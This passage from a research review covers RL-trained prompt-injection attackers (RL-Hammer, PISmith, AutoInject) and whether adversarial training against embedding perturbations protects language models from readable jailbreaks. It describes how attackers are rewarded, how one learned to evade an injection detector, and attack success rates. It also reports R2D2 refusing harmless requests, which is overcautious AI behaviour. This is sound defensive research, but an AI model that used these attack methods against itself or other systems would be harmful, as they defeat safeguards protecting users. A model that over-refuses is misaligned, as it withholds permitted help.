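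If r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, the advantage of injection i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Older algorithms such as PPO need a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and avoids training a network that is often unstable. The attacker's loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

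Here ρᵢ is the probability the updated attacker gives to injection i, divided by its probability when the attacker sampled it. Clipping removes the benefit of moving this ratio by more than ε, which is 0.2 in PISmith, so one lucky group can't change the attacker too much. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's output drifts from that of the original language model, π_ref.

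Suppose the attacker writes eight injections and one succeeds. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.33. The successful injection has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.6, and each failure has (0 − 0.125)/0.33, or about −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the single success counts as much as the seven failures combined.

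If all eight injections fail, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. The eight runs of the target then give the attacker no training signal about which injection came closest. This happens often with a robust target. If each injection has a 1% chance of working, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, and at 0.1%, over 99% contain none.

### Learning from rare successes

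Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an attacker. With plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against an undefended copy of the same model, but almost never against commercial models and models with built-in defences. Training it first on the undefended model and then on a harder target didn't help, because by then it had specialised in attacks that only worked on the undefended model.

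RL-Hammer trains its attacker against an easy and a hard target together from the start. Given a weight α between 0 and 1, an injection earns a reward of 1 if it works on both targets, α if it works only on the hard one, 1 − α if it works only on the easy one, and 0 if it fails on both. Suppose the hard target resists all eight injections in a group and the easy target follows one. That injection has the same advantage of +2.6 as in the earlier example, whatever the value of α, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The attacker therefore keeps learning, and some of what works on the easy target eventually works on the hard one. With GPT-4o as the hard target, joint training raised the ASR on it from 0% to 98%.

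RL-Hammer also drops the KL penalty. The penalty helps preserve a model's general abilities, which an attacker doesn't need, and even a small coefficient of 0.01 made the attacker clearly worse. A third change requires the attacker to enclose each injection in special markers, and even successful injections receive no reward without them. Without this rule, the injections became extremely long and repetitive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct formatting separately, the attacker learned to format its output well but neglected the attack.

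PISmith trains its attacker only against the hard target. Yin and colleagues found that an attacker trained with plain GRPO settles on the wording of its first few successes, after which its samples become nearly identical and it stops finding new attacks. They measure this by the policy's entropy, which is high when the attacker spreads probability over many tokens. PISmith adds an entropy bonus that is larger when the average reward is low. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a set limit, since an unlimited bonus would push the attacker towards random text.

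PISmith also gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. If a group's average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ, it multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}$$

The published settings are τ = 0.5 and a maximum multiplier of 5. In the group with one success out of eight, the multiplier is 4, so the success's advantage rises from about 2.6 to 10.6, four times the combined weight of the seven failures. A group with no successes has nothing to multiply, so the entropy bonus has to keep the attacker varying its injections until one works.

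An ablation on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, supports this account. The average single-attempt ASR was 87% for the full method, 57% without the extra weight and 9% without the entropy bonus. Human-written instructions also help PISmith by telling the attacker to present the injected task as a recent update that the user's request now depends on. This hint can't explain the whole result, because plain GRPO had the same instructions and reached only 5%.

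AutoInject, from Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, looks for differences between failures. It stores the best injection found so far, and a feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each new one is more likely to succeed. The feedback model first writes out its reasoning and then answers 1 or 0, and the probability it gives to 1 becomes a preference score. The total reward is

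$$R=0.7\,r_{\text{sec}}+0.3\,r_{\text{util}}+\gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}$$

where r_sec records whether the attack succeeded, r_util whether the agent also completed the user's task, and r_pref is the preference score. In AutoInject, γ is the weight on that score. It falls from 0.8 to 0.1 over the first half of the query budget, so that real successes matter more as they become common.

Eight failed injections can now receive eight different rewards, but the differences depend on the feedback model's assessment of the target, which may be wrong. GRPO's normalisation can also make a small difference count as much as a large one. If seven failures have preference scores of 0.50 and the eighth has 0.51, with all else equal, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as if it alone had succeeded. In tests on 144 banking cases with GPT-5-nano as the target, the attack success rate was 37%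 with the feedback model and 25% without it, though the confidence intervals overlap. On GPT-4.1-nano, which is much easier to attack, the difference was under three percentage points.

AutoInject resembles a search in that it starts a new policy for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, with a budget of 260 queries. It also keeps the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0 in most experiments, a hundred times the value that already hindered RL-Hammer. Different penalties may suit the two methods, because RL-Hammer trains one attacker over 40 passes through its dataset, while AutoInject makes only a few updates per case. The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a pull towards the original model, and PISmith takes a middle course by keeping only the entropy reward.

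### Settling on one strategy

An attacker can become more successful without its attacks becoming more varied. Wen and colleagues found that each trained copy of RL-Hammer tended to settle on one strategy, such as surrounding the goal with the same polite sentences whatever the goal was. Copies trained from different random seeds settled on different strategies. GRPO doesn't penalize this strategy-level mode collapse, because eight similar injections that all succeed get advantages of zero, just as eight that all fail do.

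They then added rewards for diversity, using four measures of how similar two injections are. The diversity scores improved and the ASR stayed at 97% or higher, but the attacker's strategy hardly changed. It varied capital letters and swapped words when the measure compared wording, and put an irrelevant question in front of the usual injection when the measure compared meaning. A developer can therefore collect thousands of injections that score as varied on an automatic measure but all use the same strategy.

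### What "black-box" includes

Researchers describe all of these attackers as black-box, but they use different amounts of information.

| Attacker | What it learns from the target | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR and TAP | The full reply | A model to judge replies |
| Nasr and colleagues' genetic search | Replies and the results of tool calls | A critic model |
| Nasr and colleagues' RL attacker | Replies, and in most tests token probabilities | A description of the defence |
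| RL-Hammer | Whether the action happened | A second, easier target and a set of training cases |
| PISmith | Whether the reply fulfils the goal | The user's request and the surrounding text |
| AutoInject | Whether the action happened, and optionally whether the user's task was completed | The user's request and a feedback model |

Nasr and colleagues' RL attacker is the clearest example of an attack that is called black-box but uses a grey-box signal. It revises each injection over five rounds, and GRPO updates its weights across 32 such sessions per case. For StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data, the score was the target's perplexity on the attacker's desired output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and computing it requires the target's token probabilities. It largely solves the problem of rare successes, because it falls gradually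 as the target gets closer to producing the desired output. GCG minimises essentially the same quantity, but also uses the gradient to choose its next change. AutoInject uses token probabilities too, but takes them from the attacker's own feedback model instead of the target.

Someone who plants text on a web page rarely sees the agent's reply to its user, so even an attack that needs only the agent's final outputs may assume too much access. Chen and colleagues make this objection to Nasr and colleagues' genetic search, and also object that RL-Hammer places a second model in the target's environment. They acknowledge that AutoInject's own use of a signal about the user's task is a strong assumption. An attacker can avoid it by developing injections on other models and tasks and then sending them to the real target.

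Wen and colleagues add that a provider might notice the large number of queries and ban the attacker. These limits matter less to a developer hardening a model they have full access to.

### Readable and unreadable attacks

An attacker's access to the target doesn't determine what its attacks look like. RL-Hammer is trained without a KL penalty or any rule that its injections must be fluent, but they are still mostly complete, natural sentences, because it started as a language model and such sentences earned rewards. A perplexity filter caught none of them, compared with 85% of GCG's. But a language model asked to look for prompt injections flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading this detector, the detection rate fell to zero and the ASR was still 97%.

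AutoInject has no more access to the target's internals than RL-Hammer, but much of its output is nonsense. Its policy writes only a suffix of up to 30 tokens, appended to a readable, human-written message that poses as a note from the user. The policy's instructions include examples of meaningless strings with odd symbols and repetitions, and the feedback model's criteria favour encoding and obfuscation. One family of suffixes that emerged in training repeats a Latin spelling of "hallelujah" among unrelated words. The most effective suffix in this family worked on 70 of 949 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the pattern came from the examples in the instructions. They also attribute AutoInject's advantage over random suffix changes to its more coherent text, which is hard to reconcile with suffixes like these.

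AutoInject is a black-box attacker, but much of what a model trained on its attacks learned to resist would be short, unreadable suffixes like those from GCG. To prepare a model for the injections that people write, a developer has to check the text an attacker produces as well as the attacker's access to the model.

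## What theory predicts about robustness carrying over

Training a model only on perturbed vectors doesn't expose it to attacks written in words, so a developer needs some reason to expect it to resist them. The strongest reason is a valid argument about sets, but its premises are much harder to satisfy for text than for images.

### The inclusion argument

Let 𝒮 be the set of perturbations the model trains on, as before, and let 𝒯 be every piece of text an outsider could insert. If 𝒮 contains all of 𝒯, then

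$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

because adding members to a set can never lower its maximum. A model with low loss everywhere in 𝒮 therefore has low loss on every injection, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't matter that most of 𝒮 corresponds to no text at all.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a similar hope for relaxed adversarial training, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops further. He was concerned about models that fail on inputs no adversary can construct. One example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Training can't include such an input, but someone may publish the factors later. Christiano proposed letting the adversary submit a pseudo-input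 instead, which is a description such as "an input that contains X". Training would then penalise the model if it would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. Latent adversarial training can serve the same purpose by perturbing the network's activations, which might put it into the state the factors would cause without anyone having to find them.

Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must be fairly easy for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a failure. These conditions conflict because a more permissive set of pseudo-inputs helps the adversary but may include some on which no model can behave acceptably.

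The same conflict arises with embedding attacks. If the attacker may append any 20 vectors, the set of possible attacks contains every 20-token suffix, so the inequality covers all of them. But even the models that Xhonneux and colleagues hardened did not withstand unlimited embedding attacks, so a developer has to restrict the perturbations, and the restricted set may no longer contain those suffixes.

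### Does the set contain the text?

In a hypothetical model, all token embeddings are at least 1.0 apart, and training lets each one move by up to 0.1. Replacing one token with another would move an embedding at least ten times the allowed distance, so the only text in 𝒮, the set of inputs within that distance, is the original, unattacked text. Training could reduce the worst-case loss over 𝒮 to zero without guaranteeing anything about how the model handles any injection.

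Real embeddings are less evenly spaced, but CAT's radius is similarly small, usually 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Even a 10% radius reaches from one embedding of average length to another only if the angle between them is less than 6 degrees. Variants of the same word might be that close, but an attacker who could only swap such variants could hardly change the request in a document.

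A separate obstacle is that inserted text adds positions to the prompt, while CAT perturbs only the vectors at existing positions. If an attacker adds a 60-token paragraph to a 200-token email, the model reads 260 vectors, which no perturbation of the original 200 can reproduce. A developer could reserve 60 blank positions for the attack, but the perturbation at each one would have to be large enough to reach any token in the vocabulary, which brings back the unlimited attack.

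Distance is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of inserting "not", which changes only one token but can reverse the sentence's meaning.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tested whether an attack optimised on embeddings still works after each embedding is replaced with the nearest real token. The replacement usually moved the vectors so far that the attack stopped working. This is compatible with the inclusion argument, which requires text attacks to lie in the embedding set but not the reverse. However, it shows that an attack's success with vectors is weak evidence that nearby text will also succeed.

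Perturbing activations might avoid some of these problems. The set would only have to contain the internal states that the injected text produces, not the text itself. If a middle layer represents "an instruction to forward the mail" similarly regardless of wording, a modest perturbation there could stand in for thousands of different sentences. Sheshadri and colleagues rely on a similar hypothesis, but they don't prove that the states caused by real attacks fall within the limits they set on perturbations. The added token positions also remain a problem. In a model that processes text from left to right, an injection affects the tokens after it. Perturbing those tokens' activations could imitate part of this effect, but it cannot reproduce the injected tokens themselves, which later layers continue to attend to.

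The inequality does not cover attacks outside 𝒮, and adversarial training can even make a model less robust to them. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers on small pixel perturbations and tested them on 18 other kinds of attack. In most training runs, most saved versions of the model were less robust to those attacks than before adversarial training, although earlier work with the same attacks had found that such training could help.

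### Does the search find the worst case?

The second premise is that the inner loop finds the worst perturbation in 𝒮. Continuous sets are much easier to search than tokens, but CAT takes only ten steps towards one chosen harmful reply, so it cannot rule out a worse perturbation.

A language-model attacker has the opposite problem. Its attacks are always in 𝒯 because it writes text, but it samples only a tiny part of 𝒯, and training covers only the strategies it happens to find. Strategy-level mode collapse narrows that coverage further.

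A comparison in *MIXAT* illustrates the limit. One version of Zephyr-7B, an open model, was trained only on harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to be persuasive.

| Attack on Zephyr-7B | ASR without the defence | ASR after training on persuasive rewritings |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewritings (PAP) | 87.5% | 2.5% |
| TAP | 85% | 5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 15% |
| GCG | 85% | 55% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% | 57.5% |

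The training carried over well to two other attackers that rewrite requests with a language model. Unsurprisingly, it helped much less against GCG suffixes. Human-written jailbreaks also still worked more than half the time, so training on readable attacks does not protect against readable attacks in general.

### A bound from in-context learning

The inclusion argument can't explain why training within a small ball would help against attacks outside it. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on inclusion and prove it for a much simpler model.

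Their model is a transformer reduced to one attention layer with no nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each pairing a vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a query vector whose number the model has to predict. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples, which is called in-context learning. A matrix W converts each vector into an embedding. In training, the adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the adversary moves the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, which Fu and Wang treat as the counterpart of a jailbreak suffix. They prove that the expected error R under the test attack satisfies

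$$R\;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, the first term shrinks as the training radius ε grows. Training on perturbed embeddings can therefore limit the damage from attacks on the inputs, even when those attacks move the embeddings by more than ε.

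The formula for the trained model's predictions suggests a less welcome reason for this, which is that the model responds less to all examples. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, W equal to 1 and a very large number of examples, the model predicts the correct answer divided by 1 + ε². At ε = 3, it predicts a tenth of the right value, and both attackers and legitimate examples can barely change that prediction. The O(1) term, a constant that does not shrink with ε, allows this error. An agent that responded less to every document would similarly have a lower ASR and lower benign utility. This pattern fits Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, in which wider radii generally raised robustness and lowered utility.

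Fu and Wang's proof is also limited to training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, not the loss itself, and it assumes a particular form for the initial weights. It requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input, which is a mild condition if each token is treated as a one-hot vector, because vocabularies are usually much larger than embeddings. Training also sets W, so changing ε could alter W's singular values and offset part of the gain.

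The proof's setting differs much more from that of a deployed agent. The model in the proof has no instructions to obey or ignore, no tools, and no separation between a trusted user and untrusted data. The test adversary shifts existing examples but never inserts new ones, and it succeeds by making the model's numerical output less accurate, not by causing an unauthorised action. The bound shows one way robustness can carry over, but it does not estimate how often an email containing injected instructions will succeed.

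Fu and Wang also used the bound to design a training method. Very large singular values raise the numerator and a very small one lowers the denominator, so a matrix with more even singular values should be more robust. ER-CAT adds a penalty to CAT's loss for their spread around the mean σ̄:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

ER-CAT had mixed results compared with CAT on six models under six jailbreak attacks. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, GCG succeeded 15.6% of the time with ER-CAT and 23.6% with CAT, and PAIR succeeded 4.6% of the time with ER-CAT and 13.4% with CAT, with little difference in utility. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded more often with ER-CAT (16% against 7.8%), but a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to a reference model's 65% of the time, against 37% with CAT. On Llama 3.1, that preference rate was lower with ER-CAT (30% against 46%), with no consistent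 gain in robustness.

These results are weak evidence for the role of the embedding matrix, because the comparison changed two settings at once. The weight on the robustness loss was 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, and that difference alone could trade robustness for utility, the pattern seen on Vicuna. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 also produced no consistent trend on the two models tested. Fu and Wang suggest their optimiser, AdamW, cancels much of the effect by rescaling the gradients.

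### Perturbations unlike natural data

Another argument concerns the direction of perturbations. According to the manifold conjecture, natural data lies near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A network learns how to behave near this surface, but its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) studies this using intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe the data at a given layer. The smaller this number is relative to the layer's width, the more likely a perturbation is to leave the manifold.

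For Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, the ratio was lowest in the early layers, where perturbations were more often off the manifold. Training chat models against embedding attacks therefore probably exposes them mostly to states unlike those that natural text produces.

An invented example shows why this could limit carry-over. Suppose a model uses the score au + bv to decide whether to obey a sentence, where u varies between real sentences and v is always zero for them. If b is large, a gradient attack can change the score most easily by changing v. Adversarial training reduces b, which stops the attack but leaves the score of every real sentence the same. An injection in ordinary prose works through u, so reducing b does not stop it. Training may also reduce a somewhat, but the model needs a to follow its user's legitimate instructions.

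Altinisik and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, but they argue that off-manifold examples produce better robustness, while on-manifold ones improve performance on ordinary data. Safety filters trained with their method, which perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, identified 97% to 100% of harmful prompts generated by GCG. Those prompts consist of real tokens, so training on perturbed vectors can help against some text. But GCG suffixes are highly improbable text and may also be off the manifold, so this result does not show whether the training would help against a fluent injection.

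### Predictions to test

The arguments lead to different expectations for a fair test of carry-over. In such a test, the baseline copy should get the same fine-tuning without the attacks, so that the fine-tuning itself can't explain a lower ASR.

| Argument | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A model that resists the whole perturbation set also resists readable injections of every style | Readable injections work although much stronger searches of the set find nothing, which means the set does not contain them |
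| Abstract features in deeper layers | Perturbing activations protects against injections with different wording better than perturbing embeddings does, at equal utility | Perturbing activations gives no advantage, or random perturbations of the same size do as well |
| In-context-learning bound | ASR falls as the training radius grows, probably along with the model's use of legitimate context | A wider radius leaves ASR unchanged |
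| Off-manifold perturbations | Embedding training helps much more against unreadable suffixes than against fluent injections | The gains are about equal |
| Limited coverage by text attackers | Training on a language model's attacks helps most against the strategies it found, and less against new ones | Protection is just as strong against strategies absent from training |

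## Jailbreak experiments: gradient-trained models tested on readable prompts

Most experiments on whether gradient-based training protects against readable attacks use jailbreaks. Researchers test the trained models with suffix attacks such as GCG and with readable attacks such as PAIR, TAP and PAP's persuasive rewritings. Other readable attacks include AutoDAN, which refines whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and fixed, human-written jailbreak templates.

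### Results from 2024

R2D2 trains a model on GCG suffixes, and its clearest success was against GCG. *HarmBench* reports that GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 69.4% against Zephyr 7B, an ordinary chat model built on the same base.

Xhonneux and colleagues then tested whether training on embedding attacks also protects against text attacks. They applied CAT to five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma, Phi-3-mini, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2) and attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 harmful requests. Average robustness rose considerably on every model. On Gemma and Zephyr it rose against all three attacks, but PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral. CAPO, their other algorithm, did better against PAIR, and the Phi-3-mini model trained with it resisted every attack in the main tests.

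They concluded that robustness to continuous perturbations "can extrapolate to discrete threat models". "Discrete" covers both GCG's suffixes and PAIR's prose, but the evidence was stronger for the suffixes. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but both attacks use gradients. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would have with only four models.

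Sheshadri and colleagues used six attacks to test models trained on both embedding and latent perturbations. Their Llama 3 8B results include a useful control, a copy given the same kind of refusal training without perturbations.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Undefended | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
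| Many-shot prompts combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |

Refusal training alone cut GCG's success by four fifths, so most of that improvement didn't come from the perturbations. The perturbations did make a clear difference against PAIR, the only one of the six attacks that rewrites the request in ordinary language. Refusal training alone had left the model slightly easier to break with PAIR. The side effects looked small. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

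These were the best early results for carry-over, but they had limits. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful had actually failed, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They also found the Llama 3 model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but some of their prompts worked.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack works

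*MIXAT* retested the released R2D2 and CAT models in 2025 with a wider set of readable attacks. It also introduced the at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR), which counts a request as broken if any attack in the set works on it. ASR@k, by contrast, usually counts repeated attempts with one method.

As with repeated attempts, the ALO-ASR depends on how much the attacks overlap in the requests they break. The measure reflects a real attacker's ability to switch methods, but it cannot fall as researchers add attacks. A judge that sometimes counts failures as successes also inflates it, because each added attack is another chance for a mistake.

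The table gives the results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. The last row comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests used to detect models that refuse too often.

| Test on Zephyr 7B | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 5% | 12.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 42.5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
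| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 40% | 0% |
| Any attack (ALO-ASR) | 100% | 77.5% | 70% | 15% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.8% | 33.6% | 50.8% | 74% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely and most of PAIR and TAP, but human-written jailbreaks still worked on 45% of requests and PAP on 65%. CAT's weaknesses were different. Human-written templates rarely worked against it, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded on more than 40% of requests. A low rate against one readable attack is therefore weak evidence of a low rate against another. (MixAT's ALO-ASR is 15% in the published table and 12.5% in the text, a difference of one request.)

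Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% of the time against CAT, which reverses the ranking in the table. In a test of 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a reversal this large. PAIR's results also depend on which language model writes the attacks and which judge scores them, so differences in either may explain the reversal.

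R2D2's low rates partly reflect a tendency to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused both "Tell me a story" and a command to give bomb-making instructions, but answered both when they were phrased politely. Most requests in its training data are commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands as well as harmful subjects. PAP's persuasive rewriting changes the grammatical form of a request, which may be why it still worked so often. The CAT models were similarly sensitive to phrasing, but they refused far fewer harmless requests. On 40 harmless questions written in the style of the harmful ones, R2D2 answered 30% and CAT 97.5%.

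Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. R2D2's MMLU score was within 0.1 percentage points of undefended Zephyr's, but researchers usually run MMLU without the chat formatting that surrounds a real user's message. R2D2 refuses much more often with that formatting.

### How much carries over to rewritten requests

CAT's weakness against language-model attackers was greater on newer models. *MIXAT* used the public code to train Llama 3 8B with CAT, which cut the success rate of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5% and of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%. TAP's success rate stayed at 47.5%, and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. On Qwen2.5-14B, GCG's fell from 70% to 5%, but PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%. This suggests that CAT protects against fixed templates much better than against an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompts.

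Fu and Wang found considerably more carry-over. They trained six models with CAT and with ER-CAT, the variant that also evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. They attacked each model five times per prompt and averaged the results, so their rates can't be compared with an ALO-ASR. The win rate is the share of ordinary answers that a judge prefers to those of an older reference model. Each cell lists results for the undefended model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

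| Model | GCG | PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
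| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

CAT reduced PAIR's success by a larger proportion than GCG's on four of the six models. It also cut the success rate of DeepInception, a readable, human-designed attack, from between 15% and 59% to at most 8%. One of the other token-level attacks in these tests is called AutoDAN, but it is a different method from the AutoDAN in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues and in *MIXAT*.

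This robustness came with a large loss of answer quality. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and a model that answers so poorly may also be of little use to an attacker. Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 kept the highest win rates under CAT and were also the two models on which PAIR still succeeded most often. ER-CAT did worse than CAT against PAIR only on Vicuna and Mistral, the two models on which it preserved more of the win rate. Some of the apparent carry-over to readable prompts may therefore come from the general loss of quality.

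*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested targeted latent training, comparing it with other defences on Llama 3 8B. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) did the same on that model with different test requests. Together with the two earlier studies, these papers let us compare GCG and PAIR before and after training.

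| Tests of targeted latent training on Llama 3 8B | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.7% to 0.9% | 8.9% to 3.3% |
| *MIXAT*, using the released model | 47.5% to 0% | 67.5% to 20% |
| Yi and colleagues | 20.8% to 0% | 62.4% to 11.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | 39% to 9% | 30% to 15% |

PAIR's success rate against the undefended model ranges from 8.9% to 67.5% across studies, so comparing absolute rates between them is not very informative. The changes within each study are more consistent. GCG's success fell by 77% to 100% and PAIR's by 50% to 82%, and GCG's fell more in every study. Latent training also protects against rewritten requests, but less than it does against suffixes.

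The result also depends on the training run. When *MIXAT* trained its own copy of Llama 3 with Sheshadri and colleagues' code, GCG succeeded on 17.5% of requests, PAIR on 37.5% and human-written jailbreaks on 52.5%, all well above the rates for the released model.

Yi and colleagues found the same gap between GCG and PAIR with other ways of perturbing activations. After untargeted latent training, GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time and PAIR 39%. ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse even after the attack removes the activation pattern associated with refusal, reduced GCG's success rate to 0% and PAIR's to 23.9%.

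The choice of harmful requests also mattered a great deal. Yi and colleagues tested targeted latent training against an adaptive attack that combines a hand-tuned template with random search. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 91.8% to 12.9% on requests from HarmBench, but only from 76% to 67% on those from AdvBench, the earlier collection by Zou and colleagues.

### Which prompts the training covers

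Hu and colleagues argue that these methods fail because they perturb too narrow a set of prompts. They separate two sources of error in adversarial training. One is failing to find the worst perturbation around a given prompt, and better gradient searches can reduce this error. The other is starting from a set of prompts that omits much of what people write, such as requests in the past tense or in another language.

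The experiments used a diffusion language model to find readable prompts, because it can fill in any missing part of a text, whereas an ordinary language model only continues it. The model was given the compliant opening of a harmful reply and sampled prompts that might have come before it. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests against CAT, 9% against targeted latent training and 4% against a version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes. The sampled prompts succeeded on 88%, 94% and 77% respectively, and on 98% against the undefended model.

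A low ALO-ASR shows that a model withstands the attacks tested, but another kind of readable prompt may still work. The same version of MixAT had an ALO-ASR of 15% on Llama 3 in *MIXAT*'s own tests. Hu and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, but most of the increase to 77% comes from one new attack, since none of their other attacks succeeded on more than 4% of requests.

Their defence, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), samples 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in the training data and keeps the 16 that work best on the target. It then applies CAT's embedding perturbations around those prompts. A theorem gives the reasoning. Let R_pop be the expected worst-case loss over the prompts that really lead to harmful replies, and R_diff the same loss over the sampled prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

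$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound is only informative when ε is well below 1, because two numbers between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M anyway. It supports the idea of sampling realistic prompts, but a developer would need to know how realistic the samples are before relying on it.

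DAT reduced the success rate of sampled prompts on Llama 3 to 32% and the any-attack rate to 36%. Much of this reduction doesn't show transfer to a different kind of attack, because the same kind of generator wrote the training prompts and the test attack. PAIR is a fairer test, since neither CAT nor DAT trains on it. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 13% of the time against CAT and 8% against DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 14% and 0%. MixAT did at least as well as DAT on Llama 3, where PAIR succeeded 3% of the time against it.

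When Hu and colleagues increased the number of sampled training prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the sampling attack fell from 54% to 22%. They also trained one model on the 16 most effective samples and another on the 16 least effective, adjusting both to comply with harmless requests equally often. The model trained on the most effective samples resisted 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for the other. Training on just one effective prompt per request gave 46% resistance, so adding more prompts helps little if they don't resemble ones that work.

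Training on readable prompts without perturbations was not enough either. Training on the sampled prompts alone limited the sampling attack to a 23% success rate, but GCG succeeded on 20% of requests and Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt until one works, succeeded on 88%. *MIXAT* includes a similar comparison using PAP's persuasive rewritings. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on the rewritings alone left PAIR with a 92.5% success rate, while MixAT, which also perturbs their embeddings, reduced it to 2.5%. On Llama 3, the rates were 22.5% and 2.5%.

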